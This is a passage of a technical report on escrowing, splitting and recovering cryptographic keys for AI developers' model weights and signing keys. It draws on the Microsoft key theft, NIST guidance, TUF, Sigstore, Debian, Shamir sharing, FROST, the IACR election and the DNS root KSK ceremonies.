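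The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate software flaw let it open business and government e-mail too. The Board concluded that the key would no longer have been valid if Microsoft had continued manual rotation, finished automating it or set up alerts for ageing keys. A company might hesitate to rotate keys because, as the outage shows, a badly managed rotation can lock out legitimate users. Microsoft avoided that risk by leaving an old key in use.

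When the Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. It had investigated 46 possible explanations, including theft by an insider when Microsoft created the key. In September 2023, it had said publicly that the key most probably came from a crash dump, a snapshot of a computer's memory after a failure. It soon realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but did not correct the statement until March 2024. Microsoft lacked the logs to establish how the key was taken, and the Board could not determine whether the group had taken other keys.

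Microsoft revoked the key in late June 2023, which stopped the group from using it. Almost immediately, Microsoft saw the group try to get back into the mailboxes through phishing (tricking people into giving up their login details). The group still had the e-mails it had already downloaded.

An AI developer may depend on a token-signing key that belongs to another company. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* reported in 2024 that OpenAI used Microsoft's Entra ID to check logins to its research systems. A customer of such a service cannot rotate the provider's signing keys or put them in escrow, so it can only plan how to respond if the provider loses control of one.

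### How the keys compare

The table treats Sigstore's temporary keys separately from ordinary model-signing keys, because a developer has no need to keep or recover them.

| Key | Who checks or needs it | If the developer loses it | If someone misuses it | Can the developer replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App-signing key | Operating systems and businesses that allow only approved apps | It cannot sign updates until it gets a new certificate | Malware can appear to come from the developer | Yes, but users may have to update their apps |
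| Long-lived model-signing key | People and servers that check a model before loading it | It needs a new key for new models, but old signatures remain valid | An altered model can pass as genuine | Yes, once users accept the new public key |
| Temporary Sigstore key | People and servers that check the signature against the public log | Nothing, because each signature uses a new key | Someone who controls the signing account can sign a false model, though the log will record it | It has no need to, but it must protect the account |
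| Weight-encryption key | The systems that run the model | It cannot read the encrypted weights, and loses the model if it has no other copy | Someone who has the encrypted file can decrypt and run the model | Yes, if it can still read the weights, but stolen copies remain exposed |
| Administrator or emergency credential | Staff who manage the servers | Staff may be unable to update, repair or stop the model | An intruder can change or shut down servers and may reach the weights | Usually, if another administrator or the cloud provider can restore access |
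| Token-signing key | Services that accept the tokens | New logins fail until the services accept another key | An intruder can pose as any user whose services trust the key | Yes, but a badly managed change can lock users out |

### What developers have not disclosed

OpenAI's accounts of its two incidents show where some of its signing keys had been, but not how it protects their replacements. OpenAI did not say whether the new private keys are in a hardware security module (a tamper-resistant device that can use a key without revealing it), how many people must approve a signature, or whether anyone holds a backup.

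Even less is public about the keys to stored weights. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published who can authorise decryption of its most valuable models, whether one person can do so alone, or how the company would recover if the key were lost. Outsiders have even had to guess whether the companies are building the necessary systems. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay from December 2025, said Anthropic was likely working on a private AI cloud and gave about a 70% chance that both companies would launch one by mid-2027.

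Developers have good reason to keep a key's exact location secret. They could still disclose how many people must approve its use and whether an independent custodian holds a backup, without giving a thief much help.

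## Should a signing key be escrowed at all?

Escrow suits signing keys less well than decryption keys. The owner can usually replace a lost signing key. A custodian who misuses a decryption key can read what the owner has encrypted, but one who misuses a signing key can release software or models that other people's computers will accept as the owner's. This is the main objection to applying the Windows design to an AI developer's signing keys.

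Escrow only helps the developer recover the same key. The developer could instead replace the key with a new one and get relying parties (the people and systems that check the developer's signatures) to accept it. The developer may also need to revoke the old key by telling relying parties to stop accepting it.

### Windows escrows signing keys too

Windows only partly separates signing keys from encryption keys. Credential Roaming copies signing keys stored in software just as it copies encryption keys, but it does not copy a key stored on a smart card. In Microsoft's example of an employee whose signing key is on a smart card, the certificate still roams to the laptop, but the employee has to insert the card and enter a PIN to sign an e-mail there.

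Microsoft describes a setting in Windows Server 2003 Service Pack 1 that limited roaming to encryption certificates and keys and excluded those used for signing. Later versions ignore the setting. Microsoft also warned that some encryption keys were linked to signing certificates, so keys could roam unexpectedly even where the setting worked.

Windows escrows software signing keys as a side effect of escrowing everything else, because the same domain backup key recovers both signing and encryption keys. If Dana keeps a signing key in software, an administrator who uses the backup key to read Dana's files can also sign as Dana.

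### What NIST advises

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-57, guidance on managing keys that companies may adopt voluntarily. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a draft of the sixth revision of Part 1, lists which types of key an organisation may back up. Encryption Consulting, a security company, says the draft is not yet final, so the fifth revision, from 2020, remains the current standard.

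The draft permits backing up a key that encrypts stored data, and its appendix recommends a backup for as long as the key is in use. If anyone may still need the data after that, the organisation should move the key to an archive. For a private signature key, the backup entry is "No (in general)". Barker and Barker allow exceptions, such as a certification authority's key, but require the owner to keep control of any backup. They rule out archiving a private signature key.

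Their reason is non-repudiation, which means a third party can use a signature to judge whether a particular owner signed something. A signature may also show commitment, as a handwritten one does on a contract, though Barker and Barker caution that a legal ruling would also depend on other evidence.

Suppose a developer gives a custodian a full copy of its model-signing key, and a sabotaged model later appears with a valid signature. The developer and the custodian both deny signing it. Either could have produced the signature, so it can't be used to determine which of them did.

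This argument is strongest for a key that belongs to one person. A company's release key is often stored in an automated system that several employees can reach, so a signature already shows only that someone with access used the key. Escrow would add the custodian to that group. Forgery is the greater concern for a company. Barker and Barker point out that each extra copy of a key gives attackers another place to break into and another custodian to subvert.

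Backups are even riskier for stateful hash-based signature schemes, a newer type designed to resist quantum computers. The signer uses a series of one-time keys and must never use one twice. Restoring an old backup could bring back keys the signer has already used, so Barker and Barker call for additional protection.

Even when an organisation has a good reason to back up a signing key, Barker and Barker treat recovery as a temporary measure. The organisation should compare the time needed to recover the key with the time needed to create a new one and distribute the public half. If it recovers the old key, it should use that key only for the immediate need and replace it as soon as possible.

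They are stricter still about a key that someone may have stolen. The owner must not sign anything with a stolen signature key, but it may keep using a stolen decryption key to read old data if it accepts the risk, because the data would otherwise be lost.

### Can an outside custodian leave the owner in control?

Barker and Barker define the owner of a long-lived key pair as the entity associated with the public key and authorised to use the private key. That entity can be an organisation, so a developer that kept a backup of its signing key in its own safe would meet the condition that the owner control the backup.

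An outside custodian is a harder case. The draft lets organisations store recovery information with a trusted entity at a remote site, and its advice on recovery policies mentions an external organisation as a possible keeper. But that advice is for keys in general, and signature keys are also subject to the condition about the owner's control. Whether a custodian can meet that condition depends on what the custodian holds.

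A custodian with a complete, readable copy of the signing key could sign without the developer, so that arrangement fails. If the developer encrypted the copy first and kept the decryption key, the custodian could store the copy but not use it. However, the developer would then have another key to protect, and a fire or an attack that destroyed the signing key might also destroy the decryption key.

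The developer could also split the key and give the custodian a share that is useless alone. If the developer's staff held enough shares to rebuild the key without the custodian, the developer would keep control, but the custodian could not act as a check on those staff. If recovery required the custodian's share, the custodian could not sign alone, but it could block recovery by withholding its share.

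The draft's condition seems meant to stop anyone else from signing as the owner, and a custodian with a single share can't do that. A stricter reader could object that an owner who needs someone else's cooperation isn't in control. A developer that follows the guidance voluntarily can choose either reading, but it should decide beforehand what happens if the custodian refuses to cooperate.

### When relying parties have the old key built in

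The best argument for backing up a signing key is that some keys are very hard to replace. Barker and Barker make an exception for certification authorities because an authority may be unable to distribute a new public key in time. Relying parties accept the authority's public key in advance and use it to decide which other keys to trust. Such a key is called a trust anchor. The public key at the root of the DNS, the internet's naming system, is another.

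The easiest way to prove that a trust anchor's new key is genuine is to sign it with the old private key, but an owner that has lost the old key cannot do this. A thief who has the old key can sign a false replacement. Barker and Barker acknowledge that after a root certification authority's key is stolen, distributing the new key by hand may be the only practical option.

Most developers can avoid this problem for their apps, because Apple or another authority can issue a new certificate. A developer that signs its models with a bare key has no such authority, and it may never have dealt with some of the people who built the old public key into a server or program.

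Barker and Barker suggest that the owner of a signing key can create a second key pair in advance instead of backing up the first, and distribute both public keys together. If the owner loses the main private key, they can sign with the spare, which relying parties already accept.

A file signed with a spare key while the main key still works would be a clear sign of misuse, whereas a file signed with a copy of the main key would look normal. But computers that accept both keys would load the file anyway, so someone who stole the spare could do as much damage as someone who stole the main key. Barker and Barker also warn that an attacker might compromise a key and its pre-arranged replacement together, so the developer would need to store them separately.

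### Letting a quorum appoint new keys

Under The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification for secure software updates, developers can replace most lost signing keys instead of recovering them. They sign files with one set of keys and use a separate set, the root keys, to specify which signing keys are trusted.

A program that uses TUF comes with the public root keys built in. The holders of the private root keys sign a numbered file that lists the public keys for every other job and the number of signatures each job requires. If the developer loses the key that approves new software, the root keyholders sign a new version of the file that lists a different key. Users' computers download it and stop accepting the old key. The same step revokes a stolen key, and neither case requires a copy of the old key.

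The root keys work as a quorum. Each holder has a complete key and signs separately, and the user's computer accepts the file only if it has valid signatures from a set number of different keys.

The root keyholders can also replace their own keys. If version N of the root file requires kₙ signatures and version N+1 requires kₙ₊₁, a computer that trusts version N accepts version N+1 only if it has:

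- valid signatures from at least kₙ of the root keys listed in version N
- valid signatures from at least kₙ₊₁ of the root keys listed in version N+1.

In the specification's example, version 1 requires two signatures and version 2 requires three. Version 2 must therefore have signatures from at least two of the keys listed in version 1 and at least three of those listed in version 2. A key listed in both versions can count towards both totals. The old keyholders approve the change, and the new ones prove that they can use their keys.

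A computer that has missed several changes downloads every version in order and checks each against the one before. The versions in between can have expired, as long as the last one is current. A computer that has been switched off for a year can therefore catch up without anyone visiting it.

This works only while enough of the old root keys survive to reach the required number. Otherwise, nobody can sign a new version that existing computers will accept. The keyholders can replace stolen keys in the normal way if the thief has too few to form a quorum. A thief who has enough can appoint any signing key they like. The specification advises assuming that such an attacker has already installed malware on users' machines, and describes safe recovery as nearly impossible.

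### Sigstore's root keys

Sigstore, the service that lets people sign models with temporary keys, uses TUF to protect its own root. According to Sigstore, each of the five root keyholders has one key on a hardware device, and three of the five must sign. Sigstore could lose two root keys and still replace them, and someone who stole two could not appoint new keys.

*Announcing the Sigstore Root Key ceremony* (2021), from the open-source software foundation CNCF, describes how the first keyholders would create their keys during a live stream and publish the public keys for viewers to check. The organisers chose people from different companies and regions, which makes it harder for one employer or government to pressure three of them.

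The root keys are used to authenticate the services that Sigstore depends on, including the one that issues its short-lived certificates, not to sign models. Sigstore's *Threat Model* explains that an attacker who took over the certificate service could obtain a certificate in anyone's name and use it to sign malicious software. The keyholders could then revoke trust in that service and record when the attack began, so that people could still rely on earlier signatures. But if an attacker gained control of the root itself, Sigstore's administrators could not recover until they regained control of it.

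When an owner revokes a signing key, the time of any attack matters. Barker and Barker point out that relying parties can reasonably keep accepting earlier signatures if the key's owner has simply left an organisation. After a theft, someone has to work out which signatures to trust. Sigstore's public log makes this easier because it has a signed time for each entry, whereas a thief might be able to backdate an ordinary signature.

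Replacing a root also depends on the software that relying parties use. When Sigstore announced a new root, compatible programs could pick it up automatically. People using version 1 of Cosign, one of its signing tools, had to upgrade, and Sigstore was still working on a fix for the Rust version of its software.

An AI developer could use the same approach in software that downloads its models, with people outside the company holding some of the root keys. Losing the everyday model-signing key would then be manageable. A quorum of the outside keyholders could still act in the developer's name by appointing a false signing key, but several people would have to cooperate, using keys they keep offline and rarely need, and produce a new root file that others could inspect. A custodian with a copy of the everyday key could sign a false model alone, without producing a new root file.

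TUF would not help in the same way with an app-signing key, because Apple decides which certificates macOS accepts and a developer's own root keyholders cannot change that.

### How Debian backs up its archive key

Debian, a volunteer project that produces a version of the Linux operating system, backs up its archive signing key even though it replaces that key regularly. Debian uses the key to sign the files that let users' computers check downloaded software for tampering.

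Debian creates a new archive key for each release, though it used to create one every year. One of the "ftpmasters", who run the software archive, generates the key. Other members of the team check its details by telephone and add their own signatures to it. Debian then announces the public key and distributes it in its software packages well before signing anything with the new key, so many users' computers should already have it by then.

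The backup protects against losing a key between these planned changes. *FTPMaster key backup/recovery procedure* (Joerg, 2009) describes an early version. The team encrypted the private key with a very long passphrase and split the passphrase into 14 shares, any nine of which could rebuild it. Debian developers who volunteered each received one share and a copy of the encrypted key.

The team also prepared a revocation certificate, a signed statement that withdraws the key. It split the certificate's passphrase into 12 shares, seven of which were needed to recover it, and gave them to different developers. Debian (2009) reserved the certificate for emergencies, such as losing the main server and all its backups, because whoever holds the key can normally use it to make a new certificate. Owners can't do that after losing the key, so they have to prepare one in advance.

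A developer could give a custodian a certificate like this instead of the signing key. The custodian could revoke the key if the developer lost control of it, but could not sign a model. A dishonest or mistaken custodian could still cause an outage by revoking a working key. The developer could recover by introducing a new key, but might be unable to undo the harm from a malicious model that people had already run.

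Debian's current arrangement is smaller, with five backup shares, and three people must combine theirs to recover the key. The program that creates the key, *generate-archive-key*, also names the same five people as designated revokers, so any one of them can revoke the key to stop people from relying on it.

Debian's example is better evidence for split backups than for outside custody. The shareholders belong to the project, so the owner arguably keeps control, as Barker and Barker require. The quorum also protects only the split backup. Joerg mentions that the key was already in an ordinary backup, and Debian still describes the shares as an additional backup. Someone who could read the ordinary backup or take over the signing server might not need any shareholder's help.

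### Recover, replace or revoke

A developer has the strongest reason to escrow the keys that decrypt its stored weights, including any key that unwraps those keys. Barker and Barker advise keeping copies of such keys for as long as anyone needs the data.

Credentials for the systems that run models are closer to signing keys, because they let the holder act. If an organisation can quickly replace a password that only grants access, Barker and Barker see no need to back it up. They give similar advice for private keys used to log in. A second administrator or a separate emergency credential would let the developer regain access without keeping a copy of anyone's everyday credential. If a custodian held the emergency credential, the developer would have to limit and monitor its use as carefully as that of a signing key.

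A developer can replace a token-signing key by giving its services the new public key before it starts signing with the matching private key. The services can then accept both the old and new keys for a short time, which reduces the risk of locking users out. If the old key is stolen, the developer may have to revoke it immediately, and some users will need to log in again.

The table applies this reasoning to each kind of key. It leaves out Sigstore's temporary keys, which nobody needs to recover.

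| Key | If the developer loses it | If someone steals it | What a custodian could usefully hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-encryption key | Recover it from a backup | Encrypt the weights with a new key, though stolen copies remain exposed | A backup that the custodian cannot use alone |
| App-signing key | Replace it and get a new certificate | Revoke the certificate and replace the key | Nothing |
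| Model-signing key with a certificate | Replace it and get a new certificate | Revoke the certificate and replace the key | Nothing |
| Bare model-signing key | Switch to a spare, or have root keyholders appoint a new key | Revoke it and switch to a new key in the same way | A revocation certificate or one of several root keys |
| The developer's own root or certification authority key | Recover it, or replace it if enough other root keys survive | Replace it through the other root keys, or distribute a new trust anchor separately | One of several root keys, or a share of a backup |
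| Administrator credential | Replace it through another administrator or an emergency credential | Revoke it and reverse the intruder's changes | A closely monitored emergency credential |
| Token-signing key | Replace it and tell the services that check tokens | Revoke it immediately and replace it | Nothing |

A developer that escrows only its decryption keys can still expose its signing keys if it stores them in data that the escrowed keys decrypt. For example, if the developer escrows the key to an encrypted backup of a source-code repository, anyone who recovers that key and has the backup can also obtain any unprotected signing keys in it. To prevent this, the developer would have to keep its signing keys elsewhere, such as in a hardware security module that never releases them.

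## How can a key be recoverable when no one person can use it?

Organisations have three established ways to divide control of a key. With secret sharing, they split the key into pieces, and enough holders can combine their pieces to rebuild it. With threshold cryptography, the holders use their pieces to sign or decrypt together without rebuilding the key. Organisations can also keep the whole key inside a hardware security module (HSM) that works only when enough people approve.

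All three rely on a quorum, or k-of-n rule, in which at least k of the n holders must act together. This protects a key against both loss and misuse if k and n are chosen well. Otherwise, the key can be easier to lose than if one person had kept it.

### Splitting a key into shares

Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six are present. They would need 462 ordinary padlocks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir's method uses arithmetic instead of locks, so each person needs only one number, no longer than the secret.

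The simplest version uses a straight line. The secret is the line's value at x = 0, and each holder gets a different point on the line. Drawing the line takes two points, so no holder can find the secret alone.

Suppose the secret is 11, and any two of three people, Asha, Ben and Carla, should be able to recover it. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means adding or subtracting 17 until the result is between 0 and 16. The person who creates the shares, called the dealer, picks a random number, in this case 5, and uses the line

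f(x) = 11 + 5x (mod 17)

- Asha's share is f(1) = 16.
- Ben's share is f(2) = 21, which becomes 4.
- Carla's share is f(3) = 26, which becomes 9.

Any two of them can work back to f(0):

- **Asha and Ben:** the line changes by 4 − 16 = −12 in one step, which becomes 5. One step back from Asha's share gives 16 − 5 = 11.
- **Ben and Carla:** the line changes by 9 − 4 = 5 in one step. Two steps back from Ben's share gives 4 − 10 = −6, which becomes 11.
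- **Asha and Carla:** the line changes by 9 − 16 = −7 in two steps, which becomes 10, or 5 per step. One step back from Asha's share gives 11 again.

Asha learns nothing about the secret from her own share. For each possible secret from 0 to 16, exactly one line passes through her point and gives that secret. If the secret were 3, for example, the dealer's random number would have been 13, because 3 + 13 = 16. All 17 secrets are equally likely, and a faster computer would not help her choose between them. A real key is far longer, so the dealer uses a prime much larger than 17, which leaves too many possible secrets for anyone to guess the right one by luck.

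For a larger quorum, the dealer uses a curve that takes k points to determine:

f(x) = a₀ + a₁x + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ (mod p)

Here a₀ is the secret, the other coefficients are random, and p is a prime larger than both the secret and the number of holders.

The dealer can also issue new shares without changing the secret. If the new random number is 2, the line 11 + 2x gives shares of 13, 15 and 0. A thief who steals Asha's old share, 16, and then Ben's new one, 15, would calculate a secret of 0 instead of 11. Shamir recommends changing the shares often, so that a thief has to steal enough of them between changes. The holders must also destroy their old shares, because any two of those still reveal the secret.

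The main weakness of secret sharing is that the whole key exists in one place whenever someone rebuilds it. In Shamir's example, a company signs its cheques digitally, and each executive carries a card with one share of the key. A signing device accepts any three cards, rebuilds a temporary copy of the key, signs the cheque and destroys the copy. Shamir points out that the device contains no secrets between uses, so the company need not guard it against inspection. But someone who tampered with the device could make it keep the key, then sign cheques without any of the executives.

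The dealer is a similar weak point, because they see the whole key when they create the shares. A dishonest holder can also spoil a recovery. If Ben gave his share as 5 instead of 4, he and Asha would calculate 10, and Asha might not realise it was wrong. An extension called verifiable secret sharing lets holders check shares against values the dealer publishes.

### Signing without rebuilding the key

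In *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, Brandão and Peralta (2026) define a threshold scheme as one in which several parties jointly run a cryptographic algorithm "without combining the private/secret key in any single place". FROST is one such scheme for signatures. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues describe it in RFC 9591, *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol*, which is a published specification but not an official internet standard.

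FROST holders have Shamir shares of a signing key. A coordinator, who needs no secret information, passes messages between them:

1. Each participating holder generates secret random numbers, called nonces, and sends the coordinator public values calculated from them.
2. The coordinator sends the holders the message to sign and everyone's public values.
3. Each holder checks the message, uses their share and nonces to calculate a partial signature, and deletes the nonces.
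4. The coordinator adds the partial signatures together and checks the result against the group's public key.

The addition works because of the form of a Schnorr signature, the type FROST produces. A single signer with private key s and nonce r would calculate

z = r + c × s

where c is a number derived from the message and public values. Asha and Ben could recover s by doubling her share and subtracting his, since 2 × 16 − 4 = 28, which becomes 11. In FROST, they put those multipliers, 2 and −1, into their partial signatures instead.

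Suppose c is 2, Asha's nonces combine to 6, and Ben's combine to 7. Asha calculates 6 + 2 × 2 × 16 = 70, which becomes 2. Ben calculates 7 + 2 × (−1) × 4 = −1, which becomes 16. The coordinator adds 2 and 16 to get 18, which becomes 1. A single signer with the key 11 and the nonce 13 would get the same answer, because 13 + 2 × 11 = 35, which also becomes 1. Neither Asha nor Ben has revealed a share, and nobody has calculated the key.

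A FROST signature looks like one person's signature. Some versions of FROST produce signatures that existing software for Ed25519, an established signature algorithm, can check. Relying parties check a single signature, whereas under The Update Framework they have to count separate ones. A FROST signature doesn't show which holders took part, so a developer would need to keep its own record.

FROST leaves several risks:

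- **Creating the key.** A dealer who creates the shares sees the whole key. The holders can avoid this by generating the key jointly, so that nobody ever has all of it, but they need a separate protocol to do so.
- **Blocking a signature.** A holder can stop an attempt by refusing to take part or by sending a faulty partial signature. The coordinator can identify who sent the faulty one and try again without them if enough other holders are available.
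- **Reusing nonces.** A holder who uses the same nonces twice may let other participants work out secret key material.
- **Approving the wrong message.** Connolly and colleagues recommend that holders check what they sign. For a model release, the message might be a list of file hashes, and a holder would need an independent way to confirm that those hashes belong to the approved model.

In *REACTIVE*, a paper about the people who hold election keys, Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira examine a published protocol for joint key generation that is insecure when most of the holders are dishonest. In their three-person example, one dishonest holder waits for the others to publish their values, then chooses values that give the group a key the dishonest holder already knows, and the honest holder's checks all succeed. The remedy is to make every holder prove that they know the secret behind their own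 contribution.

### Joint decryption

Threshold schemes can also decrypt, which matters more for escrow because developers most need to recover decryption keys. A developer could encrypt each model's weight-encryption key with a public key and divide the matching private key among several holders. To recover a model, the holders would jointly decrypt that model's key.

Whoever received the result could then decrypt that model's weights, but the holders' private key would remain divided and the keys to other models would stay protected. If the holders had rebuilt the private key instead, anyone who copied it could decrypt every model's key, much as a thief with a domain backup key can decrypt every user's master key. Brandão and Peralta also describe a form of threshold decryption that produces the result in shares.

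### NIST's call for threshold schemes

NIST released its final call for threshold schemes on 20 January 2026, asking teams for detailed specifications, open-source code and performance tests that other experts can examine. Teams had to present their plans first, and NIST finished the third and last round of presentations in October. The three rounds produced 60 entries, including FROST and several schemes for ML-DSA, a signature standard designed to resist quantum computers.

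The original timetable set 19 October 2026 as the deadline for complete submissions and scheduled an initial NIST report for around 2027. In November, NIST still stated on its project page that it would confirm the deadlines after the third round. The process is meant to inform future recommendations, so a developer that adopts a threshold scheme now cannot yet cite NIST's approval of it.

A large quantum computer could break FROST. NIST plans to disallow its quantum-vulnerable standards for signatures and public-key encryption by 2035. Threshold versions of those algorithms would also lose approval unless an organisation combined them with a quantum-resistant scheme. A developer that used FROST for a long-lived key would therefore need to plan its replacement.

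### Keeping the key in a device that requires a quorum

An early version of Estonia's internet voting system used an HSM with a quorum. Benaloh and colleagues describe how the device generated a single key and decrypted the ballots only after enough election officials had inserted physical tokens called "cryptosticks".

The whole key stays inside one device, the HSM, whose software and hardware enforce the quorum. Officials can therefore approve a decryption without creating a copy of the key outside the HSM. But a thief who extracts the key or bypasses the HSM's approval check needs no help from the officials, whereas a thief with too few shares in Shamir's scheme cannot calculate the key.

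The officials also depend on the device to do only what they approved. In Estonia, someone who got the HSM to decrypt votes before officials removed the voters' names could have seen how people voted. An HSM can log every use of a key and produce a signed record for outsiders to check, but those outsiders still have to trust the manufacturer.

The organisation needs a backup in case the HSM fails. It can split the backup into shares, as Debian does with its archive key, but someone will have to rebuild the key to load it into a new device. Benaloh and colleagues suggest instead having several secure devices each hold one share of a key and decrypt jointly. The system can then keep working if one device fails, and using devices from different manufacturers reduces the damage from a flaw in one manufacturer's devices.

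### How many holders should have to agree?

Requiring more holders to agree makes the key harder to misuse but easier to lose. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder has a 5% chance of losing their share and a 2% chance of being corrupt, meaning that they would misuse the share or that an attacker controls it. Suppose also that what happens to one holder doesn't change the odds for the others.

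The holders lose the key if more than n − k shares disappear, because fewer than k remain. They can misuse it if at least k of them are corrupt. The binomial formula gives the probability of each, with p = 0.05 for loss and q = 0.02 for corruption:

P(loss) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from n − k + 1 to n

P(misuse) = Σ C(n, i) qⁱ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i holders from n. In a 2-of-3 arrangement, the key is lost if at least two holders lose their shares. There are three pairs of holders, so the probability is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.73%. The same calculation for misuse gives 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.00118, or about 0.12%.

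| Arrangement | Chance of losing the key | Chance of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 2% |
| Three holders, each with a full copy | 0.013% | 5.9% |
| 3-of-3 | 14.3% | 0.0008% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 0.12% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.008% |

Giving three people full copies almost removes the risk of loss but nearly triples the risk of misuse. A 3-of-3 rule makes misuse very unlikely, but the chance of losing the key is about one in seven. Both 2-of-3 and 3-of-5 carry less risk of loss and of misuse than a single holder. They follow Shamir's suggestion of setting n to 2k − 1, so the key can still be recovered if k − 1 shares are lost, and someone who steals k − 1 of the others cannot reconstruct it.

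The 3-of-5 arrangement is safer than 2-of-3 on both measures, but the developer has to find two more suitable people and replace them when they leave. The calculation also omits holders who still have their shares but refuse to cooperate. In a k-of-n arrangement, any n − k + 1 holders can block recovery, so a 3-of-3 rule gives every holder a veto, which Shamir warns can paralyse a group.

### The election nobody could count

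The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) used a 3-of-3 rule for its 2025 election. The association has run leading cryptography conferences since the 1980s, as Schneier points out in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, so its trustees were not new to cryptography.

In a notice dated 21 November, IACR (2025) explained that three members of its election committee served as trustees, each holding part of the key material for Helios, an online voting system. Helios needed all three parts to decrypt the result, so that no two trustees could secretly read the votes. Two trustees supplied their parts, but the third had permanently lost theirs in what IACR called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake".

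Nobody could decrypt the result. IACR cancelled the election and scheduled a new one for 21 November to 20 December, with the same candidates and voter list. It said it would switch to a 2-of-3 rule and give trustees a written procedure. One trustee resigned, and IACR appointed a replacement.

Benaloh and colleagues had noted in 2024 that the method Helios uses is more fragile than a single key. They say it is appealing because each trustee generates a key independently, with code short enough for an expert to review on the spot. A full threshold protocol requires trustees to exchange secret messages over several rounds, and its code is much harder to check. For three trustees in one room, they describe a simpler solution in which each trustee gives a copy of their key to the person on their left, so any two trustees have all three keys between them.

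With the illustrative figures, IACR's new rule makes losing the key about 20 times less likely and misuse about 150 times more likely, though the chance of misuse is only 0.12%. IACR could repeat its election in a month, but a developer might have to retrain a lost model.

### When the holders are not independent

The probabilities in the table are too optimistic if one event can affect several holders. A fire could destroy every share kept in an office. A manager could order an entire team to approve a request, and employees might comply for fear of losing their jobs. An attacker who found a flaw in software that all the holders use could steal every share at once.

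Suppose there is a 1% chance that something corrupts every holder at once. In a 3-of-5 arrangement, the chance of misuse rises from 0.008% to about 1%, roughly 130 times as high. The chance in a 2-of-3 arrangement is only slightly higher, at 1.1%. Adding more people from the same team would barely help, because the shared cause accounts for nearly all of the risk.

A k-of-n rule also lets any k holders rebuild the key, whoever employs them. To require outsiders in every recovery, the developer could split the key into two halves that are useless separately, one for its own staff and one for outside custodians. It would then split each half among three people, any two of whom could rebuild that half. If all six holders were independent, the earlier figures would give a 1.4% chance of losing the key and a 0.00014% chance of misuse. Either side could still block a recovery by withholding its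 half.

Key holders can appear more independent than they are. Benaloh and colleagues describe a 2022 election in Franklin County, Idaho, in which ordinary citizens acted as trustees, using devices and software that officials had given them. Each device needed its trustee's fingerprint, but the election administrator kept the devices in a safe, along with copies of the keys on thumb drives.

In Switzerland's more varied system, Swiss Post holds four keys on machines with four different operating systems, so one software flaw is less likely to expose them all. But the teams running those machines all appear to work under Swiss Post. The cantons, Switzerland's regional governments, hold other keys, which may provide more independence.

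Benaloh and colleagues also point out that organisers and technology suppliers have an incentive to weaken the separation by keeping copies of every key, because the public will probably blame them if a volunteer trustee loses one. An AI developer worried about losing its most valuable model would have the same incentive to keep a complete copy of the key, and anyone who could reach that copy would not need the quorum.

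## What does the DNS root signing key show about separate custodians?

The DNS root signing key is the closest public precedent for an AI developer that wants outsiders to share control of a signing key. The organisation that runs the key cannot use it without outsiders, and its recovery plan also relies on them. The organisation publishes its rules and broadcasts the key's use, so anyone can see how the arrangement has worked since 2010.

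### What the key signs

When a computer looks up a name such as example.org, a server called a resolver finds the answer. It starts from the root zone, which lists the servers responsible for .org, .com and the other top-level domains. DNSSEC, an extension to the DNS, adds signatures so that resolvers can detect forged answers. A resolver checks an answer by following a chain of signatures back to a trust anchor, according to *RFC 9718*.

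That anchor is the public half of the root key-signing key (KSK). The private half is used only to sign the short list of public keys that the root zone uses. One key on the list belongs to Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone and signs its contents every day. Someone who misused the KSK could replace Verisign's key with their own and forge answers for any domain, if they could also get the forgeries to resolvers.

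The relying parties are the people who run resolvers. Many never install the public key themselves, because vendors include it in software updates, as IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* explains.

ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the DNS, has entrusted the KSK to an affiliate, Public Technical Identifiers (PTI). PTI publishes its documents under an older name, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). Nobody who helps control the KSK may also help control Verisign's key.

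### Who has to take part

Under PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), using the KSK takes at least seven people, and nobody may have more than one role.

| Role | Who they are | What they control | How many must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | Staff | The safe room, together with the witness | One |
| Internal witness | Staff | The safe room, together with the administrator | One |
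| Safe security controllers | Staff, in two pairs | The safes that contain the HSMs and the credentials for activating them | One from each pair |
| Crypto officers | Outsiders | The credentials that activate an HSM | Three of seven |
| Recovery key shareholders | Outsiders | Shares of the key that encrypts the backups | Five of seven, for recovery only |

The outsiders must not be affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign. PTI has two facilities, and each appears to have its own seven crypto officers, since IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists replacements separately for east and west.

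The two groups of outsiders have different kinds of control. A recovery shareholder keeps a share in a sealed bag wherever they choose. A crypto officer takes home only a metal key to a deposit box, while the credential inside the box stays in PTI's safe room. The officers also enter a PIN, but IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) publishes it.

PTI's buildings therefore contain everything needed to sign except a few metal keys, and someone with enough time could drill through the locks those keys open. Locks, cameras and tamper-evident bags make this difficult to do unnoticed. The recovery shares offer stronger protection against PTI itself because they are kept outside its buildings.

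PTI chose these combinations so that the chance of finding enough dishonest people to fill one is below one in a million, assuming that 5% of the people in trusted roles are dishonest. The estimate depends heavily on the staff. If ICANN's managers ordered them to cooperate, only the crypto officers could still refuse independently, and the chance that at least three of seven crypto officers are dishonest is about 0.4% on the same assumption.

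PTI states that it does not escrow the KSK. It keeps the encrypted backups itself, and no outsider has a copy of the key. The recovery shareholders can still be considered custodians, because PTI would need them if it lost every HSM that could decrypt the backups. This arrangement comes close to meeting Barker and Barker's condition that the owner of a signing key control any backup, since PTI decides when to begin a recovery and the shareholders cannot sign anything with what they hold.

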